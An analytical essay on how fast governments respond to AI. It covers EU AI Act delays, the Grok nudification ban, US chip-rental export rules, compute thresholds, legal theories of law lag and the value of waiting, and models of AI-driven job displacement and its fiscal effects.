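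It is too early to say whether the ban works. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The guidelines on applying the ban are still a draft, open for comment until January 2027. The ban also covers general chatbots and image generators when such output is foreseeable and reproducible and their makers lack adequate safeguards. A company can therefore now be fined up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover before it has seen the final guidance on what is adequate. The ban will be harder to enforce against apps that operate from outside the EU.

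### What the fast responses have in common

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. After a long delay, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, released a rule against such rentals on 16 November 2026. It took effect three days later.

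Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equal to about 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it began to apply, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

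The gap had existed for three years, since a rule of October 2023 barred exports of chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China but did not expressly mention renting. BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers, but Congress did not pass it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore describes it as unclear whether BIS has the authority for everything in the new rule. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule always covered renting, which surprised companies that had read it otherwise.

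| Response | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU investigation of Grok | Image flood begins, December 2025 | Investigation opens, January 2026 | 26 days | Existing |
| EU nudification ban | Image flood begins, December 2025 | Ban applies, December 2026 | 11 months | New, added to a bill in progress |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | ChatGPT released, November 2022 | Duties apply, August 2025 | 32 months | New, added to a bill in progress |
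| US rule on renting chips | Earlier rule leaves a gap, October 2023 | Rule takes effect, November 2026 | 37 months | Existing, but disputed |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Duties apply, December 2027 | 79 months | New |

Governments seem to need existing powers to respond within weeks, but the chip rule shows that someone also has to decide to use them. WilmerHale describes a split between government departments over whether to issue the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed that it be issued, according to BIS's announcement, and nobody else had to vote on it once they had decided.

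California's treatment of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, follows the same pattern. The state barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 after several of them entered an area closed for construction, Fortune reported that month. California already licensed driverless cars, the failure was obvious, and regulators could restrict one company's permission without writing a general law.

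Visible harm helps governments act faster, but nudification apps had visible victims for years before anyone banned them. The Grok scandal was different because it involved one famous company and a huge number of images in a few days, and because a suitable bill, the Omnibus, was already going through Parliament. Without that bill, lawmakers responding to the same outrage would have had to start a new law from the beginning.

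How quickly a government announces a measure is a poor guide to how quickly it responds. President Trump announced an AI task force on 4 October 2026, according to the Washington Examiner. One person can make such an announcement quickly, but under Liu's test an announcement alone does not end a lag.

The United Nations has responded at a moderate pace, with a modest goal. Its members agreed in September 2024 to create an independent scientific panel on AI and set it up in August 2025. The panel can assess evidence but cannot bind companies or states. In GZERO Media's interview *AI is moving too fast for the world to keep up* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres called AI the "most challenging" issue facing humanity. He warned that an unchecked race between the United States and China would end in catastrophe, which the UN has no power to prevent if both refuse to cooperate.

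### Why governments take so long

EU legislation must pass several veto points, which are stages at which someone can stop a measure by refusing consent. Talks on the Omnibus failed in late April 2026 and succeeded on 7 May after nine hours, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. If they had continued through the summer, the old high-risk duties would have started without the standards. The US Congress has similar obstacles, and the bill on renting chips did not become law despite some support from both parties.

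Some of these obstacles improve the result. During the Omnibus talks, Parliament and the Council rejected a Commission proposal to drop a registration requirement for companies that decide their own systems are exempt from the high-risk rules. A single decision-maker would have saved time but removed one of the few ways for outsiders to check the companies' decisions.

Procedure adds further delay after a law is passed. American agencies normally publish a draft rule, collect comments and answer them before a final rule takes effect. BIS collected comments after its rule took effect, which saved months but meant that companies had to point out mistakes in a rule that already bound them. In the EU, a regulation often leaves details to later guidelines and secondary legislation, each with its own timetable. The Omnibus gives the Commission until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring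 high-risk systems after sale, only three months before the first of the postponed duties apply.

Lawmakers also have little evidence to work with. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, with the added risk that early action may entrench rules that don't work. AI companies hold much of the relevant information, such as their training data and internal test results, and are often unwilling to share it.

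Tests before release can also miss harms. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so a regulator who saw only the scores would have had no reason to act. With the Grok images, by contrast, anyone on X could see the problem and campaigners could count the images.

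Agencies need technical expertise to interpret evidence about AI, and Bengio and colleagues report that some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research. The Omnibus calls for the AI Office to have enough permanent staff with technical expertise to do its work "within reasonable timeframes", which suggests that the Office is short of such staff. The shortage is likely to get worse because the same law adds to the Office's work by extending its supervision to systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

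The influence of lobbying is harder to measure. Cooley reports that companies and member states complained about the original high-risk deadline, and they got a later one. But the standards were late, so many officials would probably have wanted a delay anyway. AI Law Wiki also attributes an exemption for AI in machinery to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. This is stronger evidence of influence because the exemption changes which law applies to a product as well as when. The Commission must still write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

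Rivalry between states can slow a response or speed it up. The German broadcaster DW cites a report in the business newspaper Handelsblatt that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's office delayed the Grok investigation during a tariff dispute with the United States. An American cabinet member had earlier linked lower tariffs to weaker EU technology rules. The investigation still opened within a month, so the effect on this case was small, but fear of tariffs may discourage larger measures.

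Rivalry had the opposite effect on the chip rule, because the companies that lost access were mostly Chinese. Governments seem to find it easier to restrict a rival's AI industry than their own, which is roughly what Vinge's argument from competition predicts. Quick action on export controls is therefore weak evidence that a government could act quickly on the safety of domestic models.

The AI Act's timetable has several causes. Negotiation took the most time before the law entered into force, while the official case for the 16-month postponement rests mainly on standards and authorities not being ready on time. *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* (Satariano and Kang, September 2026) describes enforcement delays in Europe and limited urgency among American lawmakers. These problems need different remedies, since more engineers at the AI Office would help with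 enforcement in Europe but would not make American lawmakers treat AI as more urgent.

### How a compute threshold goes out of date

Slow rulemaking matters less if the resulting rule stays relevant. Several governments have tried to identify the most powerful AI models by how much computation was used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations. The developer must then, among other duties, test the model for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents.

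Training compute has advantages as a trigger for regulation because a developer can estimate it before a model exists and it is much easier to measure than danger. But it works only as long as it tracks what models can do.

Inference-time scaling weakens that link by letting a model use more computing power when it answers a question, for example to reason at length or to make many attempts and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training but might need only 10²⁴ in a system that makes up the difference at inference. The EU's threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, lies between the two. According to the paper, every existing threshold regime is based on training compute, and none places a duty on inference.

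EU legislators agreed on the final shape of the AI Act in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. The first reasoning models appeared six weeks later, almost a year before the Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply.

Better algorithms were also making the threshold less effective. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that they cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen to about a sixth in the 20 months between the deal and the first duties, so by August 2025 a developer could have matched a model at the original threshold while staying well below it.

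How much this matters is disputed. Bengio and colleagues write only that inference-time scaling "may challenge" the effectiveness of thresholds. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes it as a threat to the whole approach, but notes that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference compute stops helping. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much might be unable to use most of it. The most capable models also still tend to come from the largest training runs, so the threshold still catches them. The problem lies mainly with models trained with less compute that become powerful later.

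*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping a high threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, for all models and adding a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for those whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This would catch the second model in the example, but it would replace a single number with a judgement about how a model was trained, which is easier to dispute. Much of the inference also happens after release, on customers' tasks, so a developer may not know in advance how powerful a deployed system will become.

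The EU can at least fix its threshold without passing another Act, because the Commission may update the number through secondary legislation. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it. The rule will therefore go out of date more slowly than the number, provided the AI Office has the staff to notice when a smaller model has become dangerous.

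The American chip export controls of October 2022 restricted chips based partly on how fast they exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower connections in China. About a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) switched to a measure called performance density and extended its controls to more chips, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. BIS revised the rule faster than most legislatures could have, but the companies it regulated had adapted within months.

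### Telling delay from a decision

Some of the apparent lag is deliberate. In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Companies had to comply from 15 May. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, although BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

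Officials with the power to act had considered the worldwide rule and decided against it, and a faster procedure would not have changed the outcome. Counting all of those 18 months without an effective rule as institutional lag would therefore overstate the lag. Officials were slow, however, to find a replacement and clear up the confusion. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* describes exporters asking whether even the older licence requirement from 2023 still applied to some chips.

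A useful test is whether the responsible body would have acted sooner if acting had been instant and free. For the late EU standards, it almost certainly would have. The Omnibus as a whole is harder to classify, because the two members of Parliament who led the work on it gave different accounts in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said they were "pressing the pause button" and cutting red tape to help Europe's technology companies. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said the extra time would provide legal certainty while preserving the Act's structure. The 423 members who voted for it presumably included some who wanted the duties to work properly and others who wanted fewer duties.

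Delays and decisions not to act have different remedies. More staff and simpler procedures can shorten a delay, but only persuasion or an election can reverse a decision, and some scholars argue that deciding to wait is often right. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. It has not become law, but less than three months have passed, and most bills in Congress fail because too few members want them. Its slow progress so far may be due to a crowded calendar, opposition to the ban or lack of interest, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

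## Should the law try to keep up with technology at all?

Several scholars reject the assumption, made by anyone who measures institutional lag, that law should follow technology closely. Some think law shapes technology too much to be described as following it. Others agree that law is slower than technology but think it usually should be.

### How law helps to make technology

Sheila Jasanoff, a leading scholar of science and technology studies at Harvard, traces the idea of "law lag" to Ogburn in *Making Order* (2007) and treats it as one of several stories people tell about law and science. She thinks the idea persists partly because of how scientists and judges justify their work. Scientists win prizes and patents for what is new, while judges have to base their decisions on existing statutes and precedents, so they play down anything new in their work.

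One of Jasanoff's examples is *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, a 1980 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium. The Chief Justice wrote that decisions about patents would not deter scientists "any more than Canute could command the tides". Jasanoff points out that the Court was itself being inventive, because it had in effect recognised a new type of commodity, which opened the way to new investment and research. California's supreme court later ruled that patients do not own the cells doctors remove from them, so researchers need not share the profits from discoveries based on those cells.

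Jasanoff's field calls this two-way process co-production, meaning that law and science develop together and each affects what people take to be true or permissible. According to the abstract for her November 2025 lectures, in the University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26*, the view that facts and inventions come first and norms follow "profoundly misrepresents" how law and technology are related. Fairfield goes further in *Runaway Technology*, describing law as a social technology that can keep up and is often far ahead.

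Law can affect how a technology develops. An American statute of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service provider as the publisher of what its users post. Without it, companies that depend on other people's posts might have developed very differently. Similarly, a country with no AI statute still has rules on copyright, contracts and liability, which affect the AI products companies find worth building.

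Co-production is a good reason to stop thinking of law as passive, but it doesn't show that law never lags behind technology. A court can open a market with one ruling, and legislators can then take decades to deal with the harm that follows. Jasanoff observes that in biotechnology American courts have tended to favour whoever looks like the innovator, often the party with more money. If so, law may be quicker to support a technology than to protect people from it.

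Her view also gives little support to people who want legislators to hold back. If existing law is already steering a technology, leaving that law alone is a choice with consequences. The law professor Ryan Calo starts from a similar position. His new book calls on legal scholars to take stock of society's values and configure technology to fit them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*.

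A post on the Technology Liberation Front blog also denies that technology is an outside force, but draws the opposite lesson. It quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote that society's ability to adapt is the main limit on how fast people adopt new technologies. On this view, technology cannot spread faster than society can adapt, because people would stop adopting it. That is plausible for a new accounting system, but much less so for deepfakes, whose victims did not choose to adopt the technology.

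### Filling gaps instead of chasing technology

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, questions what "keeping up" would mean. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), she notes that all conduct is already subject to law, whatever tools people use. Killing someone with a newly invented device is still murder. *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007) gives the example of cars with electric windows, which traffic rules cover without any need for clarification. She concludes that the legal problems new technology causes are "relatively rare and quite specific".

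Bennett Moses sorts these problems into four types in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007). The historical examples below come from her work, and the AI counterparts in the last column are suggestions.

| Problem | Historical example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| New conduct needs a new rule | Railways endangered workers and communities | Apps that undress people in photographs |
| Nobody knows how an old rule applies | In 1955 an English court had to decide whether a telex was more like a telephone call or a letter | A chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real person |
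| A rule covers too much or too little | Australia added computer programs to the "literary works" that copyright protects | A compute threshold that misses smaller models with heavy inference |
| The reason for a rule disappears | Landowners owned the air above their fields until people began to fly | Public consultations that assume each comment takes a person some effort |

Seen this way, comparisons of speed are somewhat less alarming. Bennett Moses objects that describing law and technology as being in a race assumes their progress can be measured. An AI model can gain 40 points on a capability index without raising any new legal questions. Several can arise, however, when people find a new use for an old model. Kaminski (2023) makes the related point that when lawyers talk about "technology", they almost always mean how society adopts and uses it.

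The claim that legal gaps are rare is weaker for general-purpose AI, which lets people do thousands of new things, than for electric windows, which let them do one. Even if only a few of those uses expose a gap, gaps could appear in many areas of law at once. *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021) addresses this by recommending that policymakers look for patterns in how AI changes what people do, in addition to studying individual applications or branches of law.

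When technology leaves a gap in the law, someone has to decide who should fill it. Bennett Moses compares courts and legislatures using an imaginary rule that anyone whose horse-drawn carriage hits a pedestrian must pay damages, even if the driver was careful. A statute with that wording probably wouldn't cover cars. If the rule came from an earlier court decision, judges could extend it to cars, since the reason for it (protecting pedestrians from fast, heavy vehicles) applies just as well.

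She found a real statute with the same weakness. An Australian law on infertility treatment regulated the transfer of an embryo to "the body of a woman". If doctors learned to grow embryos in an artificial womb, none of the law would apply to the procedure.

Courts may also hear a fairer mix of views than legislatures. Before anyone has suffered from a false statement online, few people care enough to lobby for better protection, while internet companies have a strong interest in limiting their liability. In a lawsuit, both the victim and the company have a lot to lose and can present their case. Bennett Moses therefore advises legislators to wait, see what the courts do and step in if the results are bad.

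She acknowledges that her advice has limits. Judges do not ban technologies on their own initiative, so decisions about severe or irreversible risks fall to the legislature. Usually only the legislature can fix a statute whose wording no longer fits. Lawsuits are also a poor way to settle problems with several competing aims, since each case deals with one injury. For example, a court that holds a company liable for one dangerous chatbot answer will not hear from the patients who lose useful medical information when the company tightens its safeguards.

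### Courts before statutes

*Law Proofing the Future*, by the American law professor Gregory Dickinson, makes a broader case against early legislation. The article describes a recurring cycle in which people marvel at a technology, come to fear it and then regulate it. It argues that legislators cannot foresee how people will use a new technology and have to rely on the industry for advice. California's privacy act of 2018 is one example. A property developer had funded a ballot measure on privacy, and legislators rushed their own bill through to head it off, relying partly on language from lobbyists. The law expanded users' rights, as the article acknowledges, but large firms could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

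The article's fullest case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 to catch hackers who broke into government computers. It applied to anyone who entered such a system without permission or who "exceeds authorized access". Amendments in the 1990s extended the Act to practically any computer connected to the internet and allowed private lawsuits.

By then computers were becoming standard in offices, and employers were writing policies on how staff could use them. Under a broad reading of the Act, an employee who broke such a policy by checking personal email might be committing a federal crime. Companies began to use the Act in ordinary business disputes. Prosecutors also gained wide discretion, since almost any misconduct involving a computer might violate it.

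Appeals courts disagreed about the broad reading until the Supreme Court rejected it in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. A police officer had looked up a number plate in an official database for private reasons. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to see the information, even though he misused it.

This is good evidence that a statute can do harm after people start using a technology differently, but weaker evidence that courts do better. The Supreme Court took 25 years to correct a problem that grew out of a 1996 amendment, about half the lag Ogburn found for workers' compensation. The troublesome phrase was also broad and general, a quality the article recommends in law. The dissenting justices appealed to the common law of property, under which someone who uses a thing in ways its owner has not allowed may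 be liable, so a court that relied on old principles alone could also have reached the broad reading.

The article argues for standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, over rules, such as a fixed speed limit. Standards adapt better to change because judges fill in the details later, but they leave people uncertain about what the law requires. Montana began using a reasonableness standard for daytime speeding in 1995, but its supreme court struck it down as too vague in 1998.

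Dickinson and Frazier (2025) apply the argument to AI in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*. Defamation liability depends on whether someone was at fault in releasing a false and damaging statement, and a court can apply that test to a chatbot's maker without a new statute. They concede that courts can be slow, but consider slowness a virtue when the alternative is to lock in a mistake.

Lawsuits work best for harms that are small enough to compensate and easy to trace. Someone falsely accused of fraud by a chatbot knows what happened and whom to sue, but someone who loses a job because an employer's software ranked applicants unfairly may never find out. If an accident costs more than the company is worth, the company can't pay in full, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it much less.

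### What waiting is worth

In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, explains the benefit of delaying regulation with a concept from finance, the real option. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. A company that owns an oil lease, for instance, can drill now or wait to see what happens to the price. Rinehart argues that regulators have a similar option, because a government that does not regulate this year can usually do so next year, when it knows more.

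He gives no numbers, but an example shows how the argument works. Suppose a rule would have a net cost of 10 if a technology proves benign and a net benefit of 30 if it proves dangerous, and the two are equally likely. Adopting the rule now is worth ½ × 30 − ½ × 10 = 10. If the government waits until it knows whether the technology is dangerous, it will adopt the rule only if it is, so waiting is worth ½ × 30 = 15.

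But the government may lose its chance to act. If the probability of that is q, waiting is worth 15(1 − q), which is more than 10 only if q is below one third.

A dangerous technology also does harm during the wait. Let h be the part of the 30 that a later rule would come too late to save. Waiting is then worth ½(1 − q)(30 − h), and the highest acceptable q falls quickly:

| Benefit lost during the wait (h) | Waiting is better if q is below |
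|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 6 | 17% |
| 10 or more | Never |

Faster change raises both q and h. Suppose evidence takes two years to arrive, the chance of losing control is 10 per cent a year, and a dangerous technology does one unit of preventable harm a year. The next table shows what happens if the technology develops and spreads twice as fast. Acting now is worth 10 in every row.

| | Wait for evidence | q | h | Value of waiting |
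|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 2 years | 19% | 2 | 11.3 |
| Technology twice as fast | 2 years | 34% | 4 | 8.5 |
| Technology and evidence both twice as fast | 1 year | 19% | 2 | 11.3 |

The case for waiting still holds when technology speeds up if evidence arrives correspondingly sooner, because the government is then no worse off than before. The case fails when technology speeds up and evidence does not, which is the regulatory version of the asymmetric acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear.

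Some evidence about AI arrives quickly. Engineers can test in an afternoon whether a model writes working malicious code, but learning whether children who grow up with AI companions have more trouble making friends will take years, however fast the models improve. Waiting also helps little if companies keep the relevant data to themselves. If the government still faces even odds after waiting, the rule is worth no more than it was at the start.

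### Mistakes that are hard to undo

The cost of a bad rule, assumed to be 10 in the example, also depends on how long the rule lasts. If the government could repeal it soon after the technology proved benign, the cost might be only 2. Acting now would then be worth 14, and waiting would be better only if q were below about 7 per cent, even ignoring harm during the wait. If the rule stayed for decades and cost 30, acting now would be worth nothing, and waiting would be better at almost any risk.

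Supporters of restraint think bad rules last. The Technology Liberation Front post says that governments rarely remove regulations and that an industry may feel the effects even after a regulation is gone. Dickinson and Frazier describe a California furniture flammability rule that in effect became a national standard because manufacturers sell to the whole country. People understood only later that the flame retardants used to meet it might be toxic.

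The harm from a bad rule can also be hard to see, and people who don't know they are losing something will not campaign for repeal. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that patients who die waiting for regulators to approve a good drug seldom know what they missed.

Recent AI rules have been easier to change. American officials abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply with it, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems days before they were due to start. It helped that few businesses had reorganised around either measure. By contrast, Congress took 38 years to exempt pesticide residues from the 1958 ban on cancer-causing food additives. Legislators may therefore have a fairly short period in which they can easily correct a bad rule, and laws that expire unless renewed are one way to make them review it in time.

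The case for acting early is strongest where harm is as hard to reverse as a bad rule. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall the copies. If researchers later find that the model helps people make biological weapons, q is already close to 1 for that model. Rinehart answers that regulators already have strong powers, and that for existential risks detection matters more than prevention. The Commission's investigation of Grok, which opened within a month, supports his first point. His second point is much weaker, because detecting a danger helps only if somebody can still act on it.

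Even so, the opposing sides are closer than their general statements suggest. Dickinson and Frazier accept targeted, temporary statutes for risks that are truly new and systemic, and Bennett Moses leaves severe and irreversible dangers to legislators. People who worry about the pacing problem have little reason to want a special statute for every chatbot error. The two sides still disagree mainly about how many AI risks are irreversible and whether anyone will recognise them in time.

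Irreversibility is not the only reason to act early. Governments could have banned nudification apps in any year after 2017, so q was close to zero. But h grew every year as more people became victims, and legislators learned little by waiting that the first victims could not have told them.

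## Can labour markets, welfare systems and taxes adjust in time?

When a government waits to act, the number of people who need help at once depends on how fast jobs are lost. Suppose AI eliminates 20 per cent of jobs, and everyone who loses one takes two years to find other work. If the losses are spread evenly over 40 years, 0.5 per cent of workers lose their jobs each year and about 1 per cent are out of work at any time. If the same losses are spread over four years, 5 per cent lose their jobs each year and the share out of work rises to 10 per cent.

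In both cases a fifth of the workforce spends two years out of work, so the total time out of work is the same. But two years is optimistic for the fast case, because ten times as many people would be competing for vacancies. If finding a job took three years, 15 per cent of the workforce would be out of work at the peak.

### What speed does to insurance, training and taxes

If a government pays unemployment benefits out of a levy on wages, it has to collect from people in work what it pays to people out of work:

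| | Losses over 40 years | Losses over 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Workers displaced at any time | 1% | 10% |
| Levy that replaces half of lost pay | 0.5% of wages | 5.6% of wages |
| Levy that replaces 90% of lost pay | 0.9% of wages | 10% of wages |
| New trainees a year, per 100 million workers | 500,000 | 5 million |

Most American states pay benefits for no more than 26 weeks, a quarter of the two-year search. In the fast case, 7.5 per cent of all workers would therefore be displaced and without benefits. In Denmark, by contrast, people who lose their jobs receive up to 90 per cent of their pay for two years while they retrain, according to INSEAD's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?*.

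Raising the money is probably easier than finding the teachers. A government with good credit could borrow during the four bad years and repay over the following decades, which would bring the levy back down to roughly its slow-case level. It could not spread the need for teachers over decades in the same way. Colleges would need ten times as many places, and most of them would be empty a few years later.

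The same arithmetic can be applied to current forecasts for the United States, which has a workforce of about 170 million. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimate that roughly 11 million workers in declining occupations may need new jobs over the next decade. If each search takes two years, 1.3 per cent of the workforce would be displaced at any time, which is close to the slow case. AP's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate of up to 25 million jobs lost in five years, which would put the share at about 6 per cent, on top of ordinary unemployment.

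Only about one in seven workers in the McKinsey estimate could move with little or no retraining. Roughly 85 per cent of growing jobs require a credential or certificate, so licensing rules may delay workers as much as a shortage of courses does.

One attempt to prepare is RAISE US, a nonprofit that the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded in 2026. It has more than $500 million and is starting with pilot programmes in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Spread over 11 million people, $500 million is about $45 each. Pilots are meant to show what works before anyone pays for it on a large scale, but running them first takes time. In *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants*, Raimondo told Chalfant, when asked whether there was enough time, "I think we have a bit of time", because companies must reorganise before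 AI can disrupt the labour market on a large scale.

Taxes have a different weakness in that most governments tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose wages make up 56 per cent of national income and are taxed at an average of 30 per cent, while profits make up the rest and are taxed at 15 per cent. Revenue is then 23.4 per cent of national income. If ten points of income move from wages to profits, revenue falls to 21.9 per cent, and the economy has to be about 7 per cent larger to bring in the same amount. That requires less than 0.2 per cent of extra growth a year if the shift takes 40 years, but about 1.7 per cent a year if it takes four, which would be hard to achieve while the economy is also losing jobs.

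Raising the tax on profits from 15 to about 18 per cent would also close the gap. The increase is small, but companies can move profits abroad more easily than workers can relocate, and a legislature would have to approve the change while revenue is already falling.

### When lost wages become lost demand

The discussion so far has treated the number of lost jobs as fixed. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, models a "displacement spiral" in which job losses could cause further job losses. A firm that replaces staff with cheaper AI raises its own profit, but the workers it lays off buy less from other firms. When many firms do this, sales fall below expectations, margins shrink and firms automate more to cut costs.

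Adoption in the model follows an S-curve. The share of automatable tasks that firms have actually automated at time t is

d(t) = d̄ / (1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀)))

where d̄ is the ceiling (80 per cent), t₀ is the midpoint and κ is the speed. Chen sets κ at 2. With time in years, as in the rest of the model, adoption goes from a tenth to nine tenths of its ceiling in about 2.2 years. Electric power in American factories took roughly three decades to make a comparable climb, so the model starts from very fast adoption.

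The model then tracks the labour share, which is the part of national income paid as wages:

change in labour share = − (adoption × direct substitution) − β × (shortfall in demand) + new tasks for people

The number β measures how strongly weak sales push firms to automate. Sales weaken when income shifts from wages to profits because people spend less of each dollar of profit. Chen assumes they spend 85 cents of each dollar of wages and 15 cents of each dollar of profit, so moving $100 from wages to profits cuts consumer spending by $70. Chen acknowledges that empirical estimates for profits are nearer 30 to 40 cents, which would reduce the cut to about $50.

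Three outcomes are possible. If new tasks appear faster than AI takes over old ones, the labour share holds or rises. If they appear more slowly but AI improves at a moderate rate, the labour share falls and then settles. If AI improves faster than a threshold rate, the spiral outweighs all other effects until a government intervenes. A contraction therefore requires rapid improvement in AI, slow creation of new work, and too little redistribution to replace the lost spending.

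In the simulation where AI capability grows 20 per cent a year and governments do nothing, consumption falls by 5 to 12 per cent over ten years. American consumption fell by 5 per cent in the recession of 2007–09.

That result depends heavily on how Chen set the model up. New tasks are calibrated to roughly offset displacement when capability grows 5 per cent a year and to fall behind at 20 per cent, so the model partly assumes the trouble at 20 per cent. The threshold is also doubtful. Putting Chen's parameters into the printed formula gives about 44 per cent a year, even before new tasks raise it, so the 40 per cent scenario that Chen presents as explosive would not reach it. The stability condition printed with the proof also contradicts the text, because it gets easier to satisfy as AI replaces more labour. The model is more useful for its list of channels than for estimating which growth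 rates are dangerous.

Chen calls the work a stress test, not a forecast. In 2,000 runs with randomly drawn parameters, the median run was benign, with new tasks absorbing the displaced workers. About 14 per cent produced a demand shortfall of more than 30 per cent. The 14 per cent figure is the share of assumed parameter combinations that end badly, not the probability of a crisis.

The speed of the response matters because the damage depends on the gap between lost wages and the transfers that replace them. Suppose the labour share falls by two points a year and the government replaces every lost dollar, but two years late. People are then always short by four points of national income. If the share falls by 0.2 points a year, the same delay leaves them short by only 0.4. Chen gives rough lags for each kind of policy:

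| Policy | Lag | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates and other monetary policy | 0.1–0.5 years | Cannot create new tasks or restore wages |
| Existing unemployment insurance and progressive taxes | 0–0.5 years | Designed for recessions, not permanent job loss |
| New transfers and taxes | 1–3 years | Need legislation and new administration |
| Retraining and shorter working weeks | 3–10 years | Too slow to prevent the first losses |

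In one simulation, a large transfer programme that starts after six months keeps the labour share above 40 per cent. With a programme less than a third as large that starts after more than two years, the share falls by over 40 per cent. The programmes differ in both size and timing, but Chen also finds that, for a given size, the damage grows roughly in proportion to the delay.

Officials might also be late to notice that wages are falling. Output can keep growing while wages fall, a gap that Chen calls "Ghost GDP", so the usual figures would not show a recession. Falling prices could offset some of the lost income, but mortgage payments would stay the same. The workers most exposed to AI are often well paid, and the top fifth of American earners account for an estimated 47 to 65 per cent of consumer spending. Unemployment insurance replaces little of a high salary because most states cap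 the weekly payment.

### Why losses show up before new jobs

Chen's model depends heavily on how fast new work appears. Esposito and Zhang argue that statistics make it look slower than it is. An established software company can almost immediately use AI to cut the hours each support ticket takes. Someone who uses AI to build a new product still has to test it, win approvals and find customers before hiring anyone. The lost hours therefore show up in payroll figures years before the new jobs do.

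The historical evidence comes from the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net one million or so a year. By 1998, firms that had hired their first employee in 1978 or later provided 42 per cent of payroll jobs. In the industries most exposed to automation, employment at established firms had already fallen behind by 1982, and new firms later offset some of the shortfall. The estimate of the early shortfall is statistically precise, but the estimate of the later recovery is not.

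Esposito and Zhang also built a model in which AI makes computing 50 per cent more efficient at doing people's work and makes it easier to start new projects. They compared a gain that arrives all at once with the same gain spread over seven years:

| | Sudden | Over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest fall in paid hours | 4.6% | 0.23% |
| Deepest fall in real wages | 9.2% | 0.1% |
| Paid hours recover after | 3 years | 6.8 years |
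| Paid hours after 15 years | 0.32% higher | 0.32% higher |

Both versions reach the same outcome, but paid hours fall twenty times further when the change is sudden. If people prefer more free time as their incomes rise, paid hours stay slightly below their old level even after 15 years.

In this model, wages adjust until everyone who wants work at the going rate has it, so it has no involuntary unemployment and no displacement spiral. Chen's model includes the spiral but little wage adjustment. Neither model settles the question, because each leaves out the main mechanism of the other.

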